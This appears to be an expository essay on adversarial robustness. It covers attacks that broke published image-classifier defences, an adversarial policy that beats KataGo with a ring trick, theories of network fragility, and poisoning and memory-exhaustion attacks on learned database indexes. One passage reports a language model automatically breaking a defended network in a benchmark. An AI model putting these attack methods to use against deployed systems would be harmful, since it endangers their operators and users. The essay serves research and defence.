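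The three researchers examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the system. They left out two others that came with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine relied on spoiled gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely, reducing the networks' accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and broke the seventh partly, reducing it to 55%. The other two defences used adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones. The better of them kept 47% accuracy on small colour photographs when the attacker could change each pixel by up to about 3% of its range. The researchers could not disprove its claims, but 47% accuracy is too low to call the network secure.

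They also listed five warning signs of a spoiled gradient. One is that an attack does better without access to the weights than with it, which should be impossible if both attacks work properly. Other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that a defence can spoil gradients without showing any of the five signs.

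By 2020 nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, compared with almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested thirteen recent defences from the main conferences, chosen to cover a wide range of ideas. Its attacks got past all thirteen and reduced most to the accuracy of an undefended network. These attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the defences' inventors had used. Many inventors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without working out what would break their own. In twelve cases the inventors agreed that the attack worked, and in the thirteenth they didn't reply.

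The researchers broke all thirteen defences, but they did not choose them at random, and they counted any substantial loss of accuracy as a success. Some of these attacks can now be automated, although the researchers thought this impossible because each defence needed its own attack. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, cut a defended network's accuracy from 93% to zero in one exercise from a self-study course. Every model tested failed on several other exercises, but much stronger models have appeared since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines proof, practical protection and the ability to work on large models.

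### A hidden weakness in a Go program

A picture classifier's weakness is perhaps unsurprising, because it never faces an opponent during training, whereas a Go program faces one in every game. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then examines possible continuations. Without the search, KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's hundred best players, and when it examines 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than any human.

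In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. To plan ahead, it used its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. Because the adversary would learn little from losing every game, they started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

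The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It won on something close to a technicality. It left a few stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass, then ended the game by passing too. Under the strict rules used for computer Go, KataGo scored nothing for the territory containing those stones. The researchers then wrote a rule by hand that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

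They then trained a new adversary against the program with this rule, and it found a much more serious weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the whole ring. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Without the hand-written rule, KataGo lost 97.3% of games with the same amount of search. Even when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home equipment, it lost 72% of 50 games.

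Finding this trick took about 2,200 days of computation on one graphics processor, or 14% of the computation that went into KataGo, but using it takes no computation. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the trick himself. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot that had no connection with the researchers. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the trick against KataGo and several other leading programs.

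Pelrine's games on the server were a black-box attack, because he saw only the bot's moves. The adversary did much worse against two other very strong programs that it had no access to, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It kept predicting KataGo's replies even when these opponents played different ones. Pelrine could adjust to his opponent, and he also beat Leela Zero.

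### Three attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022 David Wu, KataGo's main developer, set a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, to start from positions with such rings. Within months the original adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions of KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games using a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined this defence after another year of training, along with two others. In one, an attacker and a defender trained against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu suspected that this network had learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule breaks down on large rings. The researchers therefore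 trained a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can influence each other directly. Given enough search, it reached the level of top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals.

New attackers beat all three defences:

| Defence | New attacker | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on rings, December 2023 version | "Gift" trick, no ring | 512 | 91% |
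| Practice on rings, December 2023 version | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on rings, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained original attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

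In the gift trick, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't take a stone back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo's programmers had given the network an input that marks moves forbidden for this reason, but the trick still worked. The other attacks in the table all used rings, which differed mainly in size and in the stones inside them. A person who has learned to defend against one ring can easily defend against the others, but the networks treated each one as new.

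The defences did help. After nine rounds of training, the defender beat every earlier attacker in nearly all games. The newly trained attacker hardly ever beat it at 4,096 positions, while the original adversary had soon learned to beat undefended KataGo at that level. The attacker from the last round did better with deep search, but it had trained alongside the defender from the start, which an outsider normally could not do. However, the newly trained attacker used less than 5% as much computation as the defender, and the one from the last round used 26%. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. Collecting them is difficult because finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them.

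### Skill and robustness

Both teams had expected Go to favour the defender. KataGo is far better than people at its task, whereas a picture classifier may be no better than people at its own. An opponent in Go can only place a stone or pass, which gives him far fewer options than someone who can alter every pixel of a picture. KataGo also learned to beat opponents, so making it more robust need not weaken its ordinary play. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

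But ordinary amateurs beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. KataGo's strength therefore depends on its opponents playing more or less as it does. This is probably because both sides in self-play misjudge rings in the same way, so neither tries to punish the mistake and the training games do little to correct it. The transformer's defeat supports this explanation, because the transformer is a different type of network but was still trained through self-play. However, the experiment can't rule out a weakness in deep networks generally.

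Beating KataGo through normal play is still extremely hard. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against it two games to one in July 2026 (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). He had a two-stone head start and months of preparation, and said afterwards that he was not confident he could win consistently. Pelrine, a far weaker player, had beaten an earlier version while giving it a nine-stone head start.

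KataGo plays better when it searches more deeply, and this helped somewhat against the adversary. The adversary's share of wins fell only from 97% to 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move instead of about four thousand, which took roughly 2,400 times as much computation.

Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) offers some evidence that deliberate interference also does much more damage than chance in other games. In that study, an attacker removes some of the moves available to programs that learned by self-play. In a simplified form of poker with 50 possible states, removing well-chosen moves did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones, and in a version with 5,531 states it did 4.8 times as much. These games are tiny, though, and a Go opponent can't remove a program's moves in this way.

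## Does the weakness come from learning itself?

Nobody has written a good picture classifier by hand, so we can't test directly whether one would be as fragile as a trained classifier. Theory can partly replace that test. Some proofs about adversarial examples apply to every possible classifier for a task, including hand-written ones. Others apply only to systems that learn their rules from examples, or only to certain training methods.

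### Many weak clues

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity, which lets many tiny shifts add up. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects that the ordinary score also grows with the number of inputs. If a picture with ten times as many pixels ends up ten times as far from the threshold, the attacker is no better off. The preprint goes too far in concluding that linear models don't suffer from adversarial examples at all, since Goodfellow's one-layer classifier failed almost every time. But it is right that a large number of inputs isn't enough to make a model vulnerable. Vulnerability also depends on how much evidence each input carries compared with how far the attacker may change it.

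*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) made this precise with an artificial task. Each input has a label, +1 or −1, and contains one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue equals the label 95% of the time. Each weak clue is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average slightly above zero when the label is +1 or slightly below zero when it is −1. If those averages are +0.03 and −0.03, one weak clue alone is almost useless, but the mean of 10,000 has the same sign as the label more than 99% of the time.

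An attacker who can change every clue by up to 0.06 can shift the weak clues' average from +0.03 to −0.03, so they point to the wrong label more than 99% of the time. The same change has little effect on the strong clue, because 0.06 is far too little to turn +1 into −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs has at most 19% accuracy against this attacker. After the attack, the weak clues of a +1 input look exactly like those of an ordinary −1 input, and only the strong clue tells them apart. A classifier that follows the strong clue whenever it disagrees with the weak ones will get most attacked inputs right, but it will also misclassify the 5% of ordinary inputs whose strong clue is wrong. To reach 99%, it has to follow the weak clues in most disagreements, which makes it misclassify most attacked inputs.

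The proof does not involve training, so it applies equally to a hand-written classifier. A programmer could write a rule that uses only the strong clue and be right about 95% of the time, with or without an attacker. Tsipras and colleagues showed that adversarial training gives a simple linear classifier the same accuracy, whereas ordinary training gives it over 99% on normal inputs and under 1% on attacked ones. The programmer has an advantage because he probably wouldn't notice the 10,000 other clues, which are each nearly useless.

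Real networks show a similar pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that smaller changes could mislead the more accurate ones. On one of the paper's fitted curves, the change needed to mislead a network with 80% accuracy is about a third the size of the change needed for one with 60% accuracy.

Photographs may not force this choice on a classifier. In the artificial task the two classes overlap, so an input from one can be nearly identical to an input from the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is true of four standard picture collections. For each picture they found the most similar one with a different label, measuring distance by the largest difference in any single pixel. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour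 photographs in ten classes, the closest such pair in the training set was 0.212 apart on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, whereas attackers in experiments may usually change each pixel by at most 0.031. The gap was smallest for photographs of house numbers, at 0.094 after they removed three duplicate or very noisy examples.

If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. It assigns each picture to the class with the nearest member. A picture changed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from all the others.

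This classifier would have to know every possible picture of a cat, so nobody can build it. Yang and colleagues also note that they measured only samples, and rare pictures outside them could be closer together. Still, their measurements make it doubtful that accuracy and robustness must conflict for pictures like these. They attribute the conflict to current training methods, which made networks much more robust on the training pictures than on new ones.

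### Never far from a mistake

Another argument starts from the mistakes a classifier already makes. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 150,000 dimensions, as many as a colour photograph may have, and that a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. The mistakes are farthest from the other points when they all lie in a single round cap. Even then, the typical point is only about 0.6% of the sphere's radius away from the cap, because in so many dimensions almost the whole surface lies close to any equator. Reducing the errors from 1% to one in a million only about doubles this distance.

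Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a limit of this kind for an artificial dataset. The limit depends on the error rate but not on the type of model, and the mistakes of the networks they trained came close to it. A hand-written classifier with the same error rate would face the same limit. It could avoid the limit only by making no mistakes. That is realistic when a programmer knows the exact rule that separates the classes, but nobody knows such a rule for cats and dogs.

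The weak point of the geometric argument is its assumption about the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and that the distance between two images in pixel values doesn't quite match the difference people perceive. It says the geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

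Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, start from nearly the opposite view. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and photographs may occupy only a thin, low-dimensional surface among them. A network can learn to classify points on this surface well and still misclassify points just beside it, and an attacker can leave the surface in a great many directions. This account does depend on learning, since the network was trained on no examples from the space around the surface. But it can't be complete either, because *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites work that found adversarial examples on the surface as well.

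### Too few examples

Perhaps a robust classifier exists but the training data don't contain enough information to find it. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied two classes that form clouds of points around opposite centres in d dimensions. The clouds overlap heavily in any single dimension but hardly at all when all dimensions are used together, so one example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% accuracy. If an attacker can move every coordinate by a small fixed amount, the number of examples needed grows roughly as √d, which is nearly 400 for 150,000 dimensions. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so this shows only how fast the requirement grows.

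A single training example is the centre of its class plus a lot of noise, so a classifier built from it has a slightly wrong weight in nearly every dimension. These errors mostly cancel on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose an input that makes them add up. With more examples, the noise averages out, leaving the attacker smaller errors to exploit.

The limit applies to every learning method, and would also apply to a person who had the same examples and no other knowledge. But someone who knew the two centres could write down a robust classifier without any examples. In this case the weakness does come from learning, in the broad sense of discovering a rule from limited data.

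The size of the problem depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a task in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value undoes a small attack, and robust learning then needs no more data than ordinary learning. Scanned digits are similar, because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and adding a rounding step to a digit network gave it close to the best robustness achieved at the time against moderately strong attacks. Rounding does not solve the problem for colour photographs. An adversarially trained network was right 47% of the time on new colour photographs that had been attacked, but practically every time on attacked training photographs, as one would expect if it had too few examples.

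### Useful patterns that people cannot see

A trained network may also be fragile because it has learned something true about the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any number one can calculate from a picture. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still correlates with it after an attacker makes the worst change allowed. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not, so a network will use fragile features if they help predict labels. An attacker can then reverse those features with changes too small for people to see.

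To test this, they altered each training picture slightly until a normally trained network assigned it to a different class, then labelled the picture with that class. A picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat", although people still saw a dog. They trained a new network only on these altered pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

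| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% of CIFAR-10 images right. The last row is the most striking because every dog in its training set has the same wrong label. A network that went by visible shapes would learn to call dogs cats and fail on the test. This network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the tiny alterations, and the same patterns must occur in ordinary pictures too.

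The online journal *Distill* published several replies. In one, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations also contained faint traces of robust features. With new classes chosen at random, a linear classifier that could use only robust features reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test, so those features explain part of the accuracy in that version. With fixed classes it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so that version is much better evidence.

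Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without altering any pictures. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, had it label the training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures, with their wrong labels, scored 49.7% on the real test. He thinks the wrong labels leak what the original network knew. Ilyas and his co-authors agreed that the labels leak something, but said that it is the useful features themselves. For example, if a network associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass "frog", a new network can learn from this mistake that green suggests frogs, which is often true.

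*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) helps to decide between these views. Nakkiran altered pictures so that they misled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. The altered pictures misled the target network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas the standard attack misled the new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the training experiment with fixed classes, training on the standard alterations gave 23.7% accuracy on correctly labelled pictures, and training on his own gave 2.5%. If any labels from a trained network were enough to transfer what it had learned, his pictures should have worked too. So some adversarial examples use patterns that predict the label, and others use quirks of a single network.

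Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted this and said they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Nakkiran's result also supports their explanation that attacks transfer between separately trained networks because the networks learn many of the same fragile features.

Later work casts more doubt on how real these features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks with three methods that don't use labels, such as filling in missing parts of a picture. They trained on pictures with only fragile features or only robust ones, and compared the accuracy with what the same method achieved on ordinary pictures. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, fragile features alone gave 31% of the normal accuracy and robust features alone gave 79%. Li and colleagues conclude that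 the fragile patterns are mostly shortcuts for training on labels. They also re-examined another finding of Ilyas and colleagues, that ordinary training on pictures stripped of fragile features produces a robust network. They found much less robustness under a stronger attack.

Even if the patterns are only shortcuts, a programmer probably wouldn't write a rule for a pattern that nobody can see. This source of fragility and the accuracy that comes with it are therefore both particular to training.

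### Fitting the noise

Training can also produce a fragile classifier even when the data contain no fragile patterns. Nakkiran made pictures that were all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A programmer could separate them with one line of code that checks the average brightness. With black as −1 and white as +1, that rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel could then flip its answer on almost every test picture. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

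To reproduce a wrong label, the network has to answer "black" for one white picture and "white" for others very much like it. Its output must therefore change steeply over short distances. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved how steep such a function has to be. Take n random examples, each with an input xᵢ of d numbers and a label yᵢ between −1 and 1, and a family of functions with p adjustable parameters. With high probability, every function f in the family that satisfies

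(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ σ² − γ

also satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ C · (γ/σ) · √(nd/p)

The left side of the first line is the average squared error on the training examples. The noise level σ² is the variation in the labels that the inputs can't explain, and γ > 0 is how far the error falls below σ². Lip(f), the Lipschitz constant, is the steepest rate at which the output changes as the input moves. C stands for constants and logarithmic factors. A network with about as many parameters as examples (p = n) must have a slope of order √d somewhere. Keeping the slope gentle everywhere requires about nd parameters, d times as many.

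The theorem assumes that the parameters are not extremely large and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a condition under which a gently sloping function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Evenly filled spheres and cubes satisfy it, as do some curved surfaces. Under isoperimetry, the chance that one particular function with slope L fits n noisy labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit by luck only if p is at least about nd/L², which means L must be at least about √(nd/p).

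Bubeck and Sellke compared the theorem with experiments on handwritten digits, in what they call a highly speculative calculation. Networks in those experiments became robust somewhere between 200,000 and 3 million parameters, while the theorem suggests between 1 and 10 million. For ImageNet, the theorem suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters, but robustly trained networks at the time had at most about 1 billion. Both estimates from the theorem depend on a guess about how many dimensions the pictures really occupy.

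The theorem gives a minimum size for a robust network, but networks above that size aren't necessarily robust. It also applies only to functions that fit some of the noise in the labels. Because the proof works by counting functions, it would also apply to a short hand-written program that reproduced the wrong labels, but a programmer would have no reason to write one. Stopping training before the network starts to fit the noise can also avoid the problem.

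Researchers are still extending the result. Bubeck and Sellke left open whether it holds for two-layer networks without the limit on parameter size, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses this question. The original theorem covers functions that output a number, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that classifiers, which output a category, also need many extra parameters to be stable.

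### Inside the network

Several recent explanations concern how networks store what they have learned. A network can represent more features than it has independent directions for, which is called superposition. The features then overlap, so an attacker can change several of them slightly so that their combined effect resembles another feature that isn't in the picture. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found in small models and vision transformers that these overlaps helped predict which classes were vulnerable and which attacks transferred. Its experiments show that superposition is enough to cause the weakness, but not that it is necessary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) goes further and argues that superposition may be the main cause. Programmers normally give each quantity its own variable, so hand-written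 code has little overlap of this kind.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* looks instead at the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class. This set has a very high dimension, so it includes a huge variety of pictures that people would never put in that class, and an ordinary picture is usually close to one of them. On this account, a defence would have to reduce the dimension, and training on more attacks would help only to the extent that it did so.

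Some of the fragility exists before training starts. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) concerns networks with random weights, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) continues this line of work. A network with random weights has no task, so a changed output isn't a mistake in the usual sense. But if small changes to its input can flip its output, the network's architecture must contribute to the weakness, whatever data engineers later train it on.

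Calculating exactly how accurate a network remains under the worst allowed attack is NP-hard, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for every network. Even good approximations are hard to get. Written code is no easier to check in general, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it meets its specification. Programmers can still write a particular program in a form that makes it easier to prove correct, as the seL4 team did. Engineers can similarly build a network so that its slope never exceeds 1. The gap between the network's two highest scores for a picture then gives a distance within which no change to the picture can alter the network's answer, although the true safe distance may be larger.

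## What happens when a trained component takes over a job from written code?

A database index finds a record from its key, such as a customer number. Programmers have written indexes by hand for half a century, and researchers now train models to do the same job. Researchers can therefore attack both kinds on the same data and measure the damage to each. Good picture classifiers don't allow this comparison because they exist only as trained models.

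### Finding a record

The usual hand-written index is the B-tree, which keeps the keys in sorted order in small blocks. Above the blocks are layers of nodes that direct each lookup to the block covering the right range of keys. If each node has 100 branches, three steps can pick one block out of a million. When a block fills up, the program splits its keys equally between two blocks, in a way that keeps all the paths the same length. A lookup among n keys therefore takes a number of steps proportional to log n, whatever the keys are.

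In *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2017), Kraska, Beutel and colleagues pointed out that an index is already a kind of model, since it takes a key and returns a position. If the keys run from 1 to 100 million without gaps, each key is its own position, so the index doesn't need a search tree. For less regular keys, the program can fit straight lines to a plot of each key against its rank (its place in the sorted order). To find a record, it uses the line at that key to estimate the position, then searches nearby. Each line needs only a few stored numbers, however many keys it covers. *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (2020) found that three such indexes offered better combinations of speed and size than several of the best traditional ones, at least when all the data were in memory.

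Ordinary code does the final search, so a bad prediction wastes time or memory but never returns the wrong record. A road-sign classifier has no similar check on its predictions.

### Keys that spoil the line

An attacker can spoil the predictions if he can add records, as any customer of a shared database can. Suppose the keys are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 1,000. Each key's position is the key divided by ten, so a straight line predicts every position exactly. If the attacker adds the nine keys from 501 to 509, every key above them moves up nine places, and even the best straight line misses some keys by more than four places.

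*The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2020) was the first study of this kind of poisoning. The attacker knows all the legitimate keys and inserts up to 20% more before the owner builds the index. This raised the average squared error of the predictions by as much as 300 times on artificial data, and by between 4 and 24 times on a real list of 5,300 public salaries from Miami-Dade County.

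The damage was probably smaller than these figures suggest. A squared error 24 times as large means a typical error about five times as large, and a search that halves the remaining range at each step needs only two or three more steps to cover it. The researchers couldn't measure lookup times because the optimised code for the original learned index wasn't public. *Testing the Robustness of Learned Index Structures* (Bachfischer, Borovica-Gajic and Rubinstein, 2022) measured lookup times for two later designs, but not for a B-tree, using 1,000 artificial keys. The attack slowed the PGM-index by a factor of up to 1.3 and had no significant effect on ALEX, which leaves gaps between its records.

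The best direct comparison is Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*. The PGM-index uses as few lines as possible while keeping every key within a fixed tolerance, ε, of its predicted position. If the positions jump by more than 2ε over a tiny range of keys, no line can stay within ε of them all, so the index has to start a new one. With ε = 128, an attacker needs a run of roughly 256 neighbouring keys to force a new line. On 200 million evenly spread random keys, one line normally covers about 58,000 keys and the index needs 3,420 lines. An attacker who adds 10% more keys has enough for about 78,000 runs. Sato and his co-authors counted 83,700 lines after their attack, close to this rough estimate.

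They then gave the same poisoned data to a B+-tree, a common form of B-tree. The brackets show the change from the index without poisoned keys:

| Keys | PGM-index: size | PGM-index: lookup time | B+-tree: size | B+-tree: lookup time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon data | 10.5 MB (2.50×) | 0.96 µs (1.20×) | 62.3 MB (1.10×) | 0.95 µs (0.99×) |
| Facebook data | 5.9 MB (1.46×) | 0.78 µs (1.02×) | 15.6 MB (1.10×) | 0.80 µs (1.01×) |
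| Map longitudes | 1.4 MB (6.73×) | 0.85 µs (1.10×) | 15.6 MB (1.10×) | 0.80 µs (1.01×) |
| User IDs from a benchmark | 1.2 MB (120×) | 0.79 µs (1.22×) | 15.6 MB (1.10×) | 0.80 µs (1.00×) |

The B+-tree grew by 10% because it held 10% more keys, while the PGM-index grew by up to 120 times. Random extra keys roughly doubled the PGM-index's size on the benchmark IDs and increased it by at most 2% on the other real datasets, so nearly all the growth came from the attacker's choice of keys. The attacker chose them to hurt the PGM-index rather than the B+-tree, but a B-tree normally keeps its blocks at least half full, so even keys chosen against it could not make it grow out of proportion to the number of keys.

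Even after the attack, the PGM-index was much smaller than the B+-tree on all six real datasets, so an administrator who chose the B+-tree for safety would have used more memory than one whose PGM-index was attacked. But the attack removed most of the PGM-index's speed advantage. On the Amazon data, the PGM-index was about a sixth faster than the B+-tree before the attack and equally fast after it.

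### Insertions that crash the database

ALEX gives an attacker a better opportunity because it accepts new keys while it is running. It divides the range of possible keys among blocks and keeps a list of pointers to them. When a block becomes too slow, ALEX cuts the block's range in half, and if the list has no spare pointer for the new block, ALEX doubles the list's length. The split normally spreads the keys over two blocks. But several hundred copies of one key all fall in the same half, which is then as slow as before, so ALEX keeps splitting it and doubling the list, which after thirty doublings is about a billion times as long.

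Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2024), in *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*, exhausted the memory of machines with 64 to 384 gigabytes using between 423 and 692 insertions. The attacker needed no knowledge of the stored keys, but the database had to allow duplicates. Schuster, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Learned Systems Security*, crashed the learned index ALEX with long runs of neighbouring keys, so banning duplicates would not prevent every such attack. Their attack took about 14 million insertions and 14 seconds on a laptop-sized machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

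Neither team ran a B-tree in these tests, but it should survive them because it divides the keys themselves into equal halves and adds one block at a time. ALEX's fault is in its hand-written splitting rule, not in the fitted lines. Its designers avoided refitting the upper levels because that takes a lot of computation and is rarely necessary with ordinary keys. Schuster and colleagues think trading a worst-case guarantee for better average performance is a reliable sign of this kind of weakness.

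Slowing ALEX down has proved harder than crashing it. Jue (2026), in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, found that keys added before construction slowed lookups by at most 3%, while keys added to a running index slowed them by up to 2.8 times. Random insertions did about as much lasting damage as ones chosen with knowledge of ALEX's internals, so some of the slowdown may come from growth that ordinary use could also cause. Jue tested a B-tree only with keys added before construction. Yang and colleagues report a slowdown of up to 1,641 times, but in a version of ALEX they had modified to resist the memory attack. The original version slowed by up to 12 times on the datasets where it did not crash first.

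A trained index can also leak information. Schuster and colleagues filled a PGM-index with a victim's keys, drawn from one of two distributions, and timed an attacker's lookups of his own keys. The lookups took 13% to 24% longer with one distribution than with the other, depending on the index's error bound ε, because the index needed more lines to fit the keys and sometimes an extra level. With a B-tree, lookups took 185.2 nanoseconds for one distribution and 185.5 for the other. The PGM-index's good worst-case speed guarantees don't prevent this leak, which comes from fitting the index to everyone's data.

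The same team tested BAO, a trained component that chooses how a database carries out a query. Complicated queries often ran seconds faster if BAO had recently trained on them, so an attacker could sometimes tell that someone else had made the same query. The difference almost disappeared when the trained component was switched off.

### Bad inputs for hash tables

Hand-written data structures can also have terrible worst cases. A hash table spreads its keys over an array of buckets, using a formula called a hash function to decide which bucket each key belongs in. Normally a bucket holds about one key, so a lookup is very fast. If an attacker knows the formula, he can choose keys that all go into the same bucket. The program then compares each new key with all the earlier ones, and n insertions take

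1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2 comparisons

For 90,000 keys that is about 4 billion.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed how serious this was in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2003). Inserting about 90,000 chosen strings into a hash table in the programming language Perl took almost two hours instead of under two seconds. They also attacked Bro, a program that watches networks for intruders, using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem. Within six minutes, Bro was dropping up to 71% of its traffic. These attacks on hand-written code are at least as damaging as most of the measured attacks on learned indexes.

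Crosby and Wallach recommended universal hashing, in which the program picks its hash function h at random from a large family and keeps the choice secret. With m buckets, any two different keys x and y satisfy

Pr[h(x) = h(y)] ≤ 1/m

If the attacker chooses n keys without knowing h, each key shares its bucket with at most (n − 1)/m others on average. No set of keys is bad for most choices of h, so the attacker can't prepare a bad set in advance.

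The defence took years to be widely adopted. In 2011 Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde showed that several major web programming languages were still vulnerable to the attack. Some randomised functions were also too weak, because certain keys collided regardless of the secret. Jean-Philippe Aumasson and Daniel Bernstein designed SipHash in 2012 to prevent this, and languages such as Python and Rust adopted it.

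Randomisation works for a hash table because any key can go into any bucket. A learned index can't use it, because scrambling the keys would destroy the pattern its predictions rely on.

### Filters that say "probably"

A Bloom filter is a compact test of whether an item belongs to a set, such as the web pages in a cache. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions each map every member of the set to a position in the row, and the program sets the bits at those positions to 1. The filter accepts an item if the bits at all of its positions are 1. It never rejects a member, but it sometimes accepts an item that isn't in the set, which is a false positive.

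An attacker who knows a Bloom filter's hash functions can search for items that the filter wrongly accepts. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) reports that such false positives can make lookups in Meta's RocksDB database up to eight times slower. The remedy is again a secret, in this case a key that the program uses to scramble each item before hashing it. An attacker with limited computing power then can't do noticeably better than guessing, even after seeing the answers to many queries.

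A learned Bloom filter puts a trained model in front. The model estimates how likely an item is to be a member and accepts it at once if the estimate is high enough. Everything else goes to a small ordinary filter, which catches the members that the model missed. If the model wrongly accepts a share p of strangers and the backup filter a share b, then

false positive rate = p + (1 − p) · b

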